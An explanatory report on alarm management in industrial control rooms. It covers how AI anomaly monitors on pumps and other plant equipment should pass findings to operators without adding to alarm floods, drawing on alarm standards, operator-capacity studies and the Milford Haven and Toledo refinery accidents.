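# How AI monitors should escalate to human operators without causing alarm floods

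## Alarms, AI monitors and the control room

Refineries, pipelines, power grids and water plants run mostly under automatic control, while a few operators watch over them from a control room. An operator cannot follow thousands of measurements at once, so the control system (the computers that run the plant's valves, pumps and breakers and display their state) sounds an alarm when something needs attention. Traditionally, an engineer sets the limit for each alarm in advance, such as a minimum pressure or a maximum temperature. Some companies now add AI monitors, software that learns from data how equipment normally behaves and scores departures from it. An AI monitor can pick up faults that no single limit would catch, but it also produces more notices for people to read.

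Control room operators can already get more alarms than they can handle. On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a light and flammable oil product, escaped and caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killing two brothers who worked there. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists four safety issues, including an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can respond, commonly more than 10 in 10 minutes. AI played no part in the accident, but the accident is relevant because an AI monitor adds its findings to the same operator's workload.

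### One signal, from sensor to operator

In a town's water system, for example, a pump pushes water into the main, and a sensor on the pump's outlet turns the pressure into a small electric current. A local controller reads that current continually and may respond by itself, perhaps by speeding up the pump as pressure falls. It also sends the reading to the central control system, which compares it with an alarm limit, such as 3 bar.

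When the pressure drops below 3 bar, the system sounds a tone and adds a line to the alarm list, which shows each alarm's time, priority and type. The operator acknowledges the alarm, works out what has happened and responds, perhaps by starting the standby pump or sending a crew to look for a burst pipe. The alarm clears once the pressure has risen slightly above the limit. Without this margin, called the deadband, a pressure hovering around 3 bar would set off the alarm repeatedly.

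An operator has limited time to respond to an alarm. The OPC Foundation, an industrial data-standards body, lists "allowable response time" among the terms of IEC 62682, the international standard on alarm management. This is the longest the operator can take, after the alarm sounds, to make the correction that avoids the consequence. If homes on the hill lose water ten minutes after the alarm, the operator has to notice the alarm, understand it and act within those ten minutes.

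Both the ordinary control system and the safety system can raise alarms. In many plants the safety system is separate, with its own logic, and can stop equipment without waiting for anyone. BSI's *BS EN 62682* (2015), the British edition of the standard, counts both systems as possible parts of the alarm system, along with a log of alarms and events and a historian, the database that stores them long term.

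### What makes a signal an alarm

IEC 62682 and its American counterpart, ISA-18.2, define an alarm by the response it requires. According to the definition quoted in exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm*, an alarm is a sound or visible sign that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Under this definition, exida's *Alarm Management* explains, a limit that only triggers a control action or stores data is not an alarm, because nobody sees or hears it. A message meant for a maintenance technician is not an alarm either, nor is "pump stopped" if the pump is supposed to be stopped.

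People most easily forget that an alarm requires a response. ISA, which wrote the American standard, includes a practice question on this in its *Certified Automation Professional (CAP) Program*. Candidates must choose which element belongs to the definition of an alarm: required operator action, high priority, management approval or formal review. The correct answer is required operator action, and a condition that calls for no action is an "event".

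The other kinds of notice are easy to tell apart on the pump:

- An event record is an entry such as "pump 2 started, 14:02", which the system stores for later analysis without notifying anyone.
- A status message informs the operator that, for example, an automatic start-up sequence has finished. The standards' authors call this a notice, and it needs no timely response.
- An alert, in the standards, concerns something abnormal that does need assessment or action but fails the test for an alarm. A bearing that runs slightly warm is a good candidate. Under IEC 62682 the operator can evaluate an alert when time allows.

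Vendors call nearly everything their software reports an "alert," so this report uses the word more broadly for AI monitors. An alert from an AI monitor is any notice the monitor produces, whether or not it qualifies as an alarm.

According to exida, one reason alarm systems get out of control is that companies use the alarm list to tell operators everything they might need to know. Connecting an AI monitor directly to that list would repeat the mistake and add many more messages.

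### How an AI monitor differs from a fixed limit

Suppose a pump has always drawn about 80 kilowatts when moving 400 cubic metres of water an hour, and about 100 kilowatts when moving 500. An engineer has set two alarms, one for flow below 300 and one for power above 120. One morning the pump draws 100 kilowatts while moving only 400 cubic metres an hour. Neither alarm sounds, because both readings are within their limits. An AI monitor that has learned how flow and power go together can detect that the pump is drawing more power than usual for that flow.

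The software computes an anomaly score, a number that grows as the readings depart from what it has learned. There are three common ways to compute this score.

The first is prediction error. The model predicts from the flow that the power should be 80 kilowatts, but the measured power is 100. If the model's usual error is about 2 kilowatts, this error is ten times as large. Siemens' *Reducing pollution in Yorkshire's rivers* describes a system of this type that Yorkshire Water uses on its sewer overflows. A neural network predicts the water level from rainfall radar, and a second program grades the gap between the predicted and actual levels as stable, alert or alarm.

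Reconstruction error takes a little more explaining. Here the model, called an autoencoder, compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. On the healthy pump, flow and power rise together, so one number (roughly, how hard the pump is working) is enough to rebuild both. On the odd morning no single number fits. The model might return 450 cubic metres and 90 kilowatts, a plausible pair but not the one the sensors measured. The score is the average of the squared gaps:

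score = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a measured value, yᵢ is the model's reconstruction of it, and N is the number of values. In practice engineers first put the measurements on a common scale, so that a quantity with large numbers does not drown out the rest.

The third way is to measure how far this morning's pair of readings lies from the nearest readings on record. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, describes a version that groups past readings into dense clusters and treats any point outside them as an outlier.

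With any method, someone must choose the threshold above which the monitor produces an alert. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice matters. The researchers, working at the US nuclear regulator, trained an autoencoder on four hours of steady full-power running from a reactor simulator, with a reading every second. The seven measurements were reactor power and, for each of two recirculation pumps, the flow and two seal pressures. They first set the threshold at the highest score the model had produced on its training data, but normal running could set off the detector, so they doubled it. The detector then caught the induced faults in all 27 test runs, on average 7.4 seconds after onset, although the slowest detections took more than 40 seconds.

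These are good results on clean data from a simulator. They also show that setting a threshold means deciding how many false alerts to accept in order to catch small faults. A higher threshold produces fewer alerts but misses weaker anomalies.

### "Unusual" does not mean "dangerous"

A high score means that the readings differ from past readings, but it doesn't measure harm. The pump with mismatched flow and power may have debris in its impeller, which will get worse over weeks. A technician may have opened a bypass valve for maintenance, in which case nothing is wrong and the right response is to do nothing. The flow meter may be reading low, or the pump may be about to fail. All four could produce the same score, but each calls for a different response.

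A detector can also miss a real fault. When Villarreal and colleagues simulated a leaking heat exchanger tube, the detector's score stayed the same as in normal operation, because none of the seven measurements reflected the leak.

The score also doesn't identify the cause. To do that, the researchers added a classifier trained on labelled examples of six faults, and it identified the fault correctly in all 27 runs. But the classifier had no "normal" category, so it would have assigned a fault even to a healthy pump if the detector had not screened its input. When they retrained it with the tube leak as a seventh fault, its performance fell. Such a classifier can only choose among the categories it was given, and even when its diagnosis is correct, the operator must still decide what to do and how quickly.

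AI monitors differ from ordinary alarms mainly in how much is worked out in advance. An engineer who sets a low-pressure limit at 3 bar should already know what happens below it and what the operator can do in time. When an AI monitor reports a departure from normal, a person must still work out the consequence and the response.

### Where a finding can go

The score therefore does not settle who should hear about it. For the mismatched pump there are five possibilities:

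- A log. The system stores the score, and nobody learns of it until they go looking, perhaps after a breakdown.
- An engineer's queue. A maintenance engineer reviews the finding within hours or days, which is soon enough for slow clogging.
- An advisory display. The finding appears on a screen in the control room, with no tone and no duty to respond.
- An operator alarm. The tone sounds, and the operator has to act within a limited time.
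- An automatic shutdown. The control system or safety system stops the pump without waiting for a person.

Escalation means passing a finding from an automatic monitor to a person who is expected to judge it or act on it. The queue and the alarm both meet this definition, though they work at very different speeds. The log does not meet it, and an advisory display is a borderline case because everyone may assume that someone else has looked at it. Shutting down a pump automatically takes the decision away from the operator, who then has to run the plant without that pump.

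Control systems can already notify people in many roles besides the operator, and ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) defines alerts, prompts and notices for both operators and these other roles. Deciding which role receives a notification is part of rationalization, the review in which a company justifies each alarm and records the response to it.

### AI monitors in use

Companies in the nuclear and water industries already run AI monitors on a large scale, and most of the findings go to engineers and field crews. The fullest account is in *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* by Al Rashdan, Tylecote and colleagues (2024), who interviewed staff at a large North American nuclear utility for Idaho National Laboratory. The utility had deployed about a thousand models or more across its plants. The models send alerts to a central monitoring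 team of engineers and analysts, who investigate and then work with the plant concerned. Staff credited the software with catching degrading equipment early enough to prevent failures.

Staff also said that errors could account for up to 80% of the anomalies the software detected, and they mainly blamed unreliable sensors. The software found deviations well but was poor at identifying their causes. Staff remarked that it relied mostly on traditional statistics, with less advanced machine learning than one might expect. This hardly matters for escalation, because an alert from a statistical model that learns normal behaviour from data poses the same problem as one from a neural network.

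The other large deployments are at British water companies. Southern Water's *£7m AI problem predictor project goes live* reports monitors on 1,458 pieces of equipment at 600 sites, under a six-year contract agreed in autumn 2025. The monitors read a motor's electrical signature from its control cabinet, so the pump itself needs no sensor. By the company's count, a year-long trial detected 63 equipment failures and avoided about £5 million in damage and penalties. The trial is hard to judge because the company gives no figure for false alerts. South West Water has around 12,000 sensors in its sewers. According to the University of Exeter's *Researchers develop AI to help South West Water detect pipeline problems*, AI learns what is normal for each part of the network so that the company can send crews to suspected blockages.

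Adoption appears more limited elsewhere. ERCOT lists detecting unusual market prices among its current uses of machine learning, while its review describes detecting unusual voltages as something the technique can do. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, found that AI methods are not commonly used to detect cyberattacks on these systems. The 18 practitioners they interviewed often struggled with tasks that follow detection, such as diagnosing an alarm, and had little trust in vendors' technology. SSM (2025), the Swedish nuclear regulator, observes that most earlier AI applications in the nuclear industry suited only specific, detailed scenarios.

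*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples of established and potential uses of AI, including models that analyse control-system data and alert operators that corrective action may be needed. The agencies expect that some safety thresholds can shift from fixed limits to anomaly detection as companies' processes mature. They also warn that erroneous AI alarms can distract operators and lead to further human error.

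Keeping every finding in the engineers' queue also causes problems. At the nuclear utility, findings about inefficient heat exchangers and turbines did not reach control room operators automatically. Al Rashdan and colleagues count this among the system's failings because it delays corrections and raises the risk of equipment damage. But a feed in which up to four in five findings may be wrong is poorly suited to triggering an audible alarm. Designers therefore need to decide which findings an AI monitor should show operators, how soon and in what form, so that operators understand the plant better with the monitor than without it.

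## Alarm floods and the limits of operator attention

The number of findings an AI monitor can usefully send to a control room depends on how many the operator can handle. Under industry guidance, the limit for alarms is about 10 in 10 minutes, and anything faster is an alarm flood. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws on ISA-18.2 and a British guide, EEMUA 191, to define a flood as over once the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes.

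The lower threshold for ending a flood keeps one long flood from counting as several short ones, much as a deadband does for a single alarm. If four successive ten-minute periods bring 14, 8, 6 and 4 alarms, the flood spans the first three and lasts 30 minutes. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, considers it equally acceptable to count only periods with more than ten alarms, which would make this flood ten minutes long. VanCamp managed alarm product marketing at Emerson, a maker of control systems, and was a voting member of the committee behind ISA-18.2.

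In either version, the number is only an example of an alarm rate at which operators fall behind. Operators who are handling difficult alarms or talking to a field crew on the phone can fall behind at a lower one.

### One fault, many true alarms

A few faults can be enough to cause an alarm flood. Pipes and cables connect the equipment in a plant, so a disturbance in one place soon changes readings elsewhere. In VanCamp's example, a pump that shuts down unexpectedly sets off three alarms: pump failure, low outlet flow and low outlet pressure. A shutdown can also trigger automatic actions by the control system, which set off further alarms.

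Suppose that a dip in the electricity supply stops the main pump in the town water system described earlier. Over the next ten minutes the effects might spread like this:

- The main pump produces the three alarms in VanCamp's example.
- The control system tries to start the standby pump, which fails to start because of the same electrical fault. That adds one alarm.
- A booster station further up the hill no longer receives enough water and shuts down to protect itself. The operator gets alarms for low pressure at its inlet, the shutdown itself, low flow and low outlet pressure.
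- The tank at the top of the hill runs low, and pressure drops in two districts, for three more alarms.

That makes 11 alarms, enough for a flood. All are accurate and result from a single electrical fault, but none identifies that fault.

Engineers also tend to choose alarm limits for a plant at full production. Low flow is abnormal while a pump should be running and expected once it has stopped, but the alarm sounds in both cases. When a plant changes state, many of these alarms sound at once. According to *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood*, a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, plants that review their alarms typically lower their average alarm rate, but most see no real improvement in their floods.

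*Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) summarises 90 months of data from 37 operator consoles in working plants belonging to members of the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group. Every console reached at least 10 alarms in 10 minutes at some point, and 60% went above 100 at least once. Peak rates had little to do with how thoroughly a company had reviewed its alarms. HPOG, a group concerned with human performance in oil and gas, gives higher peaks of 220 alarms in 10 minutes in oil and gas, 180 in petrochemicals and 350 in power generation.

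### Where the figure of ten comes from

The figure of 10 alarms in 10 minutes dates from 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published the first edition of its guide. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the guide described fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after an upset as manageable and more than 20 as "hard to cope with". Metzger's *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2* quotes the more guarded full wording for the lower band, "should be manageable, but may be difficult". EEMUA therefore expected some difficulty even with fewer than 10 alarms. Its target for normal running was much lower, at less than one alarm in 10 minutes.

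Metzger traces the targets in EEMUA's guide *Alarm Systems* (now in its fourth edition, 2024) to a study of industry norms, *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998). The study surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator. A survey can show what plants do and what their staff find tolerable, but it does not measure the alarm rate at which operators start to miss alarms. ISA-18.2 adopted similar values in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 built on both documents in 2014, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. VanCamp, a member of the ISA committee, writes that the targets rest largely on the participating companies' practical experience, and that validating them needs more research on human performance.

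Some of the early resistance came from engineers who thought the targets unrealistically strict. The ASM Consortium responded with a 2004 study by Reising, Downs and Bayn that modelled how people respond to alarms. According to Metzger, the study found the targets appropriate for an operator's workload. This gives the targets some support, though the consortium had also backed producing the guide it was checking.

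### Experiments with students and operators

Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested people at different alarm rates. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned the work. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, Uhack (2010) put 39 volunteers through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator. Five scenarios listed alarms in order of time, and the other five grouped them by priority. The rates were 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in 10 minutes.

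Response times did not differ among the four lower rates. At 20 they rose significantly, and Uhack calls the loss of performance between 10 and 20 severe. Grouping alarms by priority reduced the loss. The journal version, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), recommends no more than one alarm per minute, which matches the EEMUA figure. But the experiment tested no rate between 10 and 20, so performance could have started to fail anywhere in that range. The participants were students, and each run lasted only ten minutes.

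*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) repeated the exercise with 25 pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per 10 minutes. The students had faced equal numbers of high- and low-priority alarms, but for the operators 5% were high priority and 80% were low, as the guidance suggests. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per 10 minutes. The operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, according to Chemical Processing.

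Those times explain why operators fall behind. At 30 alarms in 10 minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds. An operator who needs 26 seconds for each will finish 23 in that time and leave seven waiting. After an hour, about 40 will be waiting. A queue did form in the experiment, and the operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

When the professionals tried the students' scenarios, the two groups performed about equally at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. So part of the sharp drop that Uhack found was probably due to inexperience.

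The Chemical Processing account, co-written by one of the Louisiana researchers, treats the published limits as conservative. It also notes that the experiments included no other work, so they measure an upper limit. In a real upset, operators also adjust the process, talk to colleagues outside and try to find the cause. If an operator can spend half the time on alarms, they can handle 11 or 12 in 10 minutes at 26 seconds each. Nobody derived the EEMUA figure this way, but the calculation shows how a limit of about 25 in the laboratory can be consistent with about 10 at work.

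Even 10 alarms can be too many. An article in Chemical Engineering argues that operators can keep up that rate only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple, such as a stopped pump with a spare to start. The display also matters. *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014) tested three layouts of the alarm list on 31 people and found that both speed and accuracy depended on the layout.

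The figure of 10 alarms in 10 minutes is reliable enough to conclude that nobody can work through 100 in that time, but too rough to predict whether a particular operator can manage 12.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

In the accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, two operators faced alarms arriving far faster than in any of these experiments. The refinery had no AI monitor, so the accident is evidence only about how people respond to alarms.

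HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how, during an electrical storm on a Sunday morning, lightning started a fire at the unit that distilled crude oil. The storm also disturbed several other units. During the morning, staff shut down all of the Pembroke Cracking Company's units on the site except the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

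Part of that unit was a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. The valve on its outlet was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in and filled the column. The liquid could then escape only through the pressure-relief system, which led towards the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas. A vessel called a knockout drum stood in front of the flare to catch any liquid, but it filled too, and liquid entered an outlet pipe designed for gas.

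The pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited 110 metres away and exploded about five hours after the trouble began. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, records 26 injuries and no deaths, and notes that very few people were on site that Sunday afternoon. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes how staff faced a barrage of alarms for those five hours. The control system had about 2,040 configured alarms, 87% of them high priority. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every two to three seconds. HSE took that count from the only alarm journal that survived, so it is a minimum.

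At the guideline rate of 10 alarms per operator every 10 minutes, two operators could have handled about 21 of the 275 alarms. If they had done nothing else and spent only the 26 seconds per alarm that Buddaraju's operators needed, they could have answered about 49. At that speed, one operator would have needed almost two hours to answer all 275.

Even noticing the right alarm would have been hard at this pace. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* describes an experiment in which people had to detect particular alarms when a new alarm arrived every one, four or eight seconds. The pace affected how well they did, but the proportion of alarms that were targets did not. At Milford Haven, the interval between alarms was between one and four seconds.

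Unlike Buddaraju's participants, the operators also could not use priority to decide which alarms needed immediate attention, because 87% of the configured alarms, about 1,775, were marked high priority. Under the 5% guideline, only about 100 would have been.

The most important alarm, for the flare drum, came earlier, at 12.56, about 25 minutes before the explosion. HSE found no evidence that anyone saw it. The 10.7 minutes that HSE counted began about a quarter of an hour later. If alarms arrived at the same rate in between, some 350 followed the flare drum alarm before the count began. In a passage that Hewitt and Andow reproduce, HSE wrote that "warnings of the developing problem were lost in the plethora of instrument alarms".

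The alarm flood was one of several causes of the explosion, which HSE attributes to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems during the upset. Poor maintenance had left a valve in a state that did not match its display. The screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that far more liquid was entering the column than leaving it. Staff also kept trying to run a unit they should have shut down.

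The change to the flare drum may have mattered more than any of the alarms. According to Marsh, the drum originally had an automatic system that pumped liquid to storage at a high rate. Years before the accident, the company replaced this with a slow recycling system that wasted less product. HSE found that the company did not assess the possible consequences of the change. The original pumps might have emptied the drum even with nobody watching the alarm list. Marsh gives the rupture of a corroded bend in the outlet pipe as the basic cause, whereas HSE's summary emphasizes the liquid that should never have reached the pipe.

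With fewer alarms, the valve would still have been shut and the pipe still weak, but two people would have had a better chance of realising, in the hours they had, that the vessels were filling.

### Correct alerts can cause a flood too

HSE considered many of the alarms at Milford Haven unnecessary, but even an accurate monitor can produce too many alerts. Suppose the water company puts a separate detector on each of 60 signals, and the electrical fault that stopped the main pump disturbs 30 of them. The monitor produces 30 correct alerts, so its precision, the share of alerts that correspond to a real event, is 100%. With the 11 ordinary alarms, the operator now has 41 notices about one fault, four times the guideline for 10 minutes.

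Detectors are likely to react together in an upset for much the same reason that fixed limits do. A model trained only on normal operation has no examples of the system with its main pump stopped, so many readings will look unusual at once. They stay unusual until the plant recovers, so a monitor that issues a new alert every time it takes a reading could repeat all 30 alerts many times.

How engineers group the signals therefore affects the operator's workload. The autoencoder that Villarreal and colleagues tested combined seven measurements into a single score, so a fault that disturbed all seven would trigger one alert, whereas seven separate detectors could trigger seven. The combined score shows the operator that something has changed but not where, though it takes up much less of the operator's time.

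An AI alert may also take longer to handle than an ordinary alarm, because the operator has to work out the consequence and the response during the upset. Ten ordinary alarms at 26 seconds each take up four minutes and 20 seconds of a ten-minute period. If an AI alert takes two minutes, the operator has time for only two of them in the remainder, even with no other work. The two minutes are a guess, and the real time will vary with the finding and the display, but any alert that needs diagnosis will take up the time of several simple alarms.

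An AI monitor could in principle have helped at Milford Haven. A model that had learned how the flow into the debutaniser relates to the flow out of it might have detected the shut valve while the control system still showed it as open. A single clear message about this early in the morning could have led someone to stop the feed. In the last ten minutes, the same message would have appeared among at least 275 alarms, and the operators would probably have missed it, as they apparently missed the flare drum alarm.

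## Why average alarm rates hide dangerous days

Companies check whether operators can keep up by counting the alarms in the control system's log and comparing the totals, often monthly, with published values. Monthly totals describe ordinary running fairly well, but they can look acceptable even when operators lost track of an upset that month. A company that judged an AI monitor by its average number of alerts could also miss the times when operators couldn't keep up.

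### How to count alarms

Suppose a burst main disturbs the town's water system on an otherwise quiet day, with one operator on duty. Four successive ten-minute periods bring 14, 38, 16 and 4 alarms, and another 30 arrive at scattered times over the rest of the 24 hours. An engineer can summarise these 102 alarms in several ways:

- The average alarm rate is the number of alarms each operator receives, divided by the time. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so the rate is 102 ÷ 144, or about 0.7 alarms in 10 minutes.
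- The percentage of periods in flood is the share of ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms. Three periods out of 144 is 2.1%.
- The peak rate is the largest count in any ten-minute period, which is 38.
- The flood duration, counted until the rate drops below 5, is 30 minutes.
- The alarm count of the flood is 14 + 38 + 16, or 68.

The average of 0.7 would satisfy the usual guidance, yet the operator had 38 alarms in 10 minutes. Chemical Engineering describes the peak rate as a simple measure of how difficult the worst flood was. But the peak also depends on where the periods begin. If the 38 alarms had come between 14.05 and 14.15, an engineer using ten-minute periods that start on the hour might have counted 19 in one period and 19 in the next. A ten-minute window that moves forward minute by minute would have included all 38.

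Engineers use other measures to decide which alarms to fix. One is the share of all alarms that comes from the ten most frequent. If ten faulty alarms produce half the total, repairing them halves the operator's load. Engineers also count chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly within a short time, and fleeting alarms, which come and go quickly without repeating. Both are nuisance alarms, and a failing sensor or a missing deadband often causes them. Engineers separately count standing alarms that have been active for more than 24 hours, which ISA calls stale. They also track the priority distribution, which is the percentage of alarms at each priority level.

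IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sorts these measures by the state of the plant. Average rate and stale alarms apply when the plant is stable, while peak rate and time in flood apply during upsets. According to the guidance, operators need alarms most during an upset, when most alarm systems fail, and do not really need them when the plant is stable. So the average alarm rate, which many companies start with, mainly describes the periods when operators need alarms least.

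### Which values are targets

VanCamp's table for Emerson draws on ISA-18.2, EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682. It pairs each target with an action limit, a worse value at which a company should investigate.

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | more than 3 |
| Average alarms in an hour | fewer than 12 | more than 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | less than 1% | more than 5% |
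| Time in flood | less than 1% | more than 5% |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 10 |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | less than 1% to about 5% | more than 20% |
| Chattering and fleeting alarms | 0 | more than 5 |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | fewer than 5 on any day | more than 5 |
| High-priority share of alarms that sound | about 5% | more than 15% |

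The IChemE Safety Centre is stricter about the average. Its target is about one alarm every 10 minutes, and it rates more than two in that time as poor. It reasons that an operator needs roughly 10 minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover.

EEMUA's values overlap with these. It limits the alarm rate in steady running and after an upset. It also sets a target of fewer than 10 standing alarms on average, according to a paper by ABB, which makes control systems. ABB calls the figures rough estimates that each control room has to adapt. For worse upsets, CSB quotes EEMUA as describing 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as "definitely excessive" and very likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system. A company can use these bands to judge how bad a flood was, but they do not require it to act on a bad one.

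ISA-18.2 sets its targets for at least 30 days of data. It also recommends analysing the number of floods and each flood's duration, alarm count and peak rate, but provides no targets for these four measures. The lack of targets is hard to reconcile with the maximum of 10 alarms in any 10 minutes, which IChemE Safety Centre attributes to ISA and IEC. A plant that met that maximum would never have a flood, so it would not need a 1% allowance for floods. In practice, a limit of 10 gives engineers only a pass or a fail, so a period with 11 alarms fails just as one with 281 does.

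### The day of the Toledo fire

Operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo faced 281 alarms in one ten-minute period on 20 September 2022. The problems began early that morning, when a pressure-relief valve chattered at the unit that treats naphtha with hydrogen and staff made an emergency shutdown. From about 7.00 until the fire, the console covering this and several neighbouring units received at least 10 alarms in every ten-minute period except two, which had five and three.

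The evening was worse. A new shift took over at about 16.50, and a few minutes later a change in the crude oil feeding the main distillation tower set off another wave of alarms. From then on, every ten-minute period had at least 24 alarms. Naphtha began to overfill a drum at the top of the tower, and at 17.41 an operator opened a valve that sent more of it to a gas-processing unit. Liquid overflowed from there into the fuel gas mix drum, which should have held gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

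The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 18.10. It had high priority and its own colour, and the refinery relied on the operator's response to it as a safeguard. But an operator did not radio the staff outside until 18.17, just after a second alarm sounded for an even higher level. The console received 55 alarms in that time. Buddaraju measured a response time of 26 seconds per alarm at high alarm rates, so one person would have needed almost 24 minutes to answer them all.

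Outside, two employees released naphtha from the drum onto the ground. They may have believed the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas. The vapour ignited at 18.46, and the valve that fed the overflow stayed open until 19.04.

CSB counted 3,712 alarms between 6.50 and 18.49, an average of one every 12 seconds for 12 hours. For four of those hours, the rate was above 50 alarms per 10 minutes. CSB's comparisons assume one operator, which was normal for this console. Two operators sharing the worst 10 minutes equally would still have had 140 alarms each, well within the range where EEMUA expects operators to give up on the system.

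How much the flood contributed is harder to establish. CSB concludes that it overwhelmed and distracted the operators and delayed their responses, and one operator described feeling "very overwhelmed" as alarms kept "pouring in". The seven minutes before the radio call fit that account. But the fire started 29 minutes after the call, and to stop the naphtha in that time, someone would have had to work out where it was coming from. CSB also blames missing automatic safeguards, poor guidance for abnormal situations, the failure to shut the unit down and the refinery's failure to learn from earlier incidents. An automatic shut-off triggered by a high liquid level could have stopped the overflow without anyone reading an alarm.

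### How a month absorbs a disaster

BP had its own scheme for rating alarm performance, with three grades: "target", "improving" and "challenging". Its main measures were the average number of alarms an hour and the percentage of ten-minute periods with more than 10. CSB used the scheme to rate the console in 2022:

| Period in 2022 | Alarms an hour | Ten-minute periods above 10 alarms | BP rating |
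|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% | target |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% | improving |
| July (start-up) | 31.17 | 13.13% | challenging |
| August (start-up) | 15.39 | 3.94% | improving |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% | improving / target |
| 20 September | 254.50 | 68.75% | challenging |

There was no sign of the fire the day before, when the alarm system was in flood for one ten-minute period out of 144, or 0.69% of the day. On the 20th, it was in flood for 99 periods, or 16.5 hours.

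The daily figures include the aftermath of the fire. An average of 254.5 alarms an hour makes about 6,100 for the day, so about 2,400 came outside the 12 hours that CSB counted, many of them presumably because of the fire. The quiet early morning lowers the average. Over the 12 hours up to the fire, the operators received about 309 alarms an hour.

A monthly average dilutes the day much further. Suppose that the other 29 days of September had all been like an average day in January:

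average rate = (29 × 4.85 + 254.5) ÷ 30 ≈ 13.2 alarms an hour

periods in flood = (29 × 0.18% + 68.75%) ÷ 30 ≈ 2.5%

Both results fall between the values for March and August, which were both rated "improving". The results miss the targets in VanCamp's table but don't reach its action limits. Even with the worst day in the refinery's recent history included, this imaginary September would have looked better than August, when the crude unit restarted after a partial shutdown. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's stricter table, the average of 2.2 alarms in 10 minutes would be poor, but the flood time would still fall just inside the middle category.

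In the month of the fire, only the peak rate would clearly have crossed VanCamp's action limit. January would have crossed it too, with more than 10 alarms in eight ten-minute periods (0.18% of the month), so a simple pass-or-fail test would have put the best-rated months in the same class as the month of the fire.

CSB uses a simpler calculation to criticise the 1% target. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a plant can spend 7.2 of them in flood and still meet the target. If a seven-hour upset falls within a single shift each month, the operator on that shift can be overwhelmed while the site reports good performance. The target also doesn't limit how many alarms arrive during a flood. The 7.2 hours contain 43 full ten-minute periods, which could bring about 470 alarms at 11 per period or about 12,000 at 281 per period, and the percentage of time in flood would be the same.

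EEMUA tried to deal with this problem before the fire. Nicolson (2014), in *EEMUA 191*, explains that the guide's third edition separates steady running from upsets. For upsets, engineers take the worst ten-minute period of each day and average these daily peaks over the month. This is an improvement, but the average can still hide a bad day. If the worst period has five alarms on each of 29 days and 281 on the remaining day, the average is about 14, which is below the band that EEMUA calls hard to cope with. The third edition also has engineers plot each day as a separate point, which makes the peak of 281 easy to see.

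Ratings can also change while the plant stays the same. When Nicolson rated one set of data under both the second and third editions, the result went from mostly "robust" to "stable" because the third edition had redefined the categories. A company comparing several years therefore needs to recalculate the older ratings by the same rules.

### What CSB recommended

CSB asked ISA to add targets to ISA-18.2 for the number of alarm floods and for each flood's duration, alarm count and peak rate. At a minimum, it wanted a peak rate above which a company must improve its alarms. It cited EEMUA's bands and the ASM Consortium's advice to assess the impact of alarms whenever the peak exceeds 50 alarms in 10 minutes. CSB argues that with such targets the refinery could have analysed its floods after earlier upsets and improved its alarms.

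However, BP's own guidance already classed more than 50 alarms in 10 minutes as "challenging", and sites had to look for improvements after upsets. They also had to hold weekly reviews and have an action plan with resources when a main measure reached that grade, as both did in July. The console was in flood for 13.13% of that month, or about 98 hours. CSB did not determine whether the refinery had complied with the guidance over the long term, so it is uncertain whether an additional target in an industry standard would have led to action that BP's own limits had not. A published standard might still have more influence, since companies and regulators could use it to compare sites.

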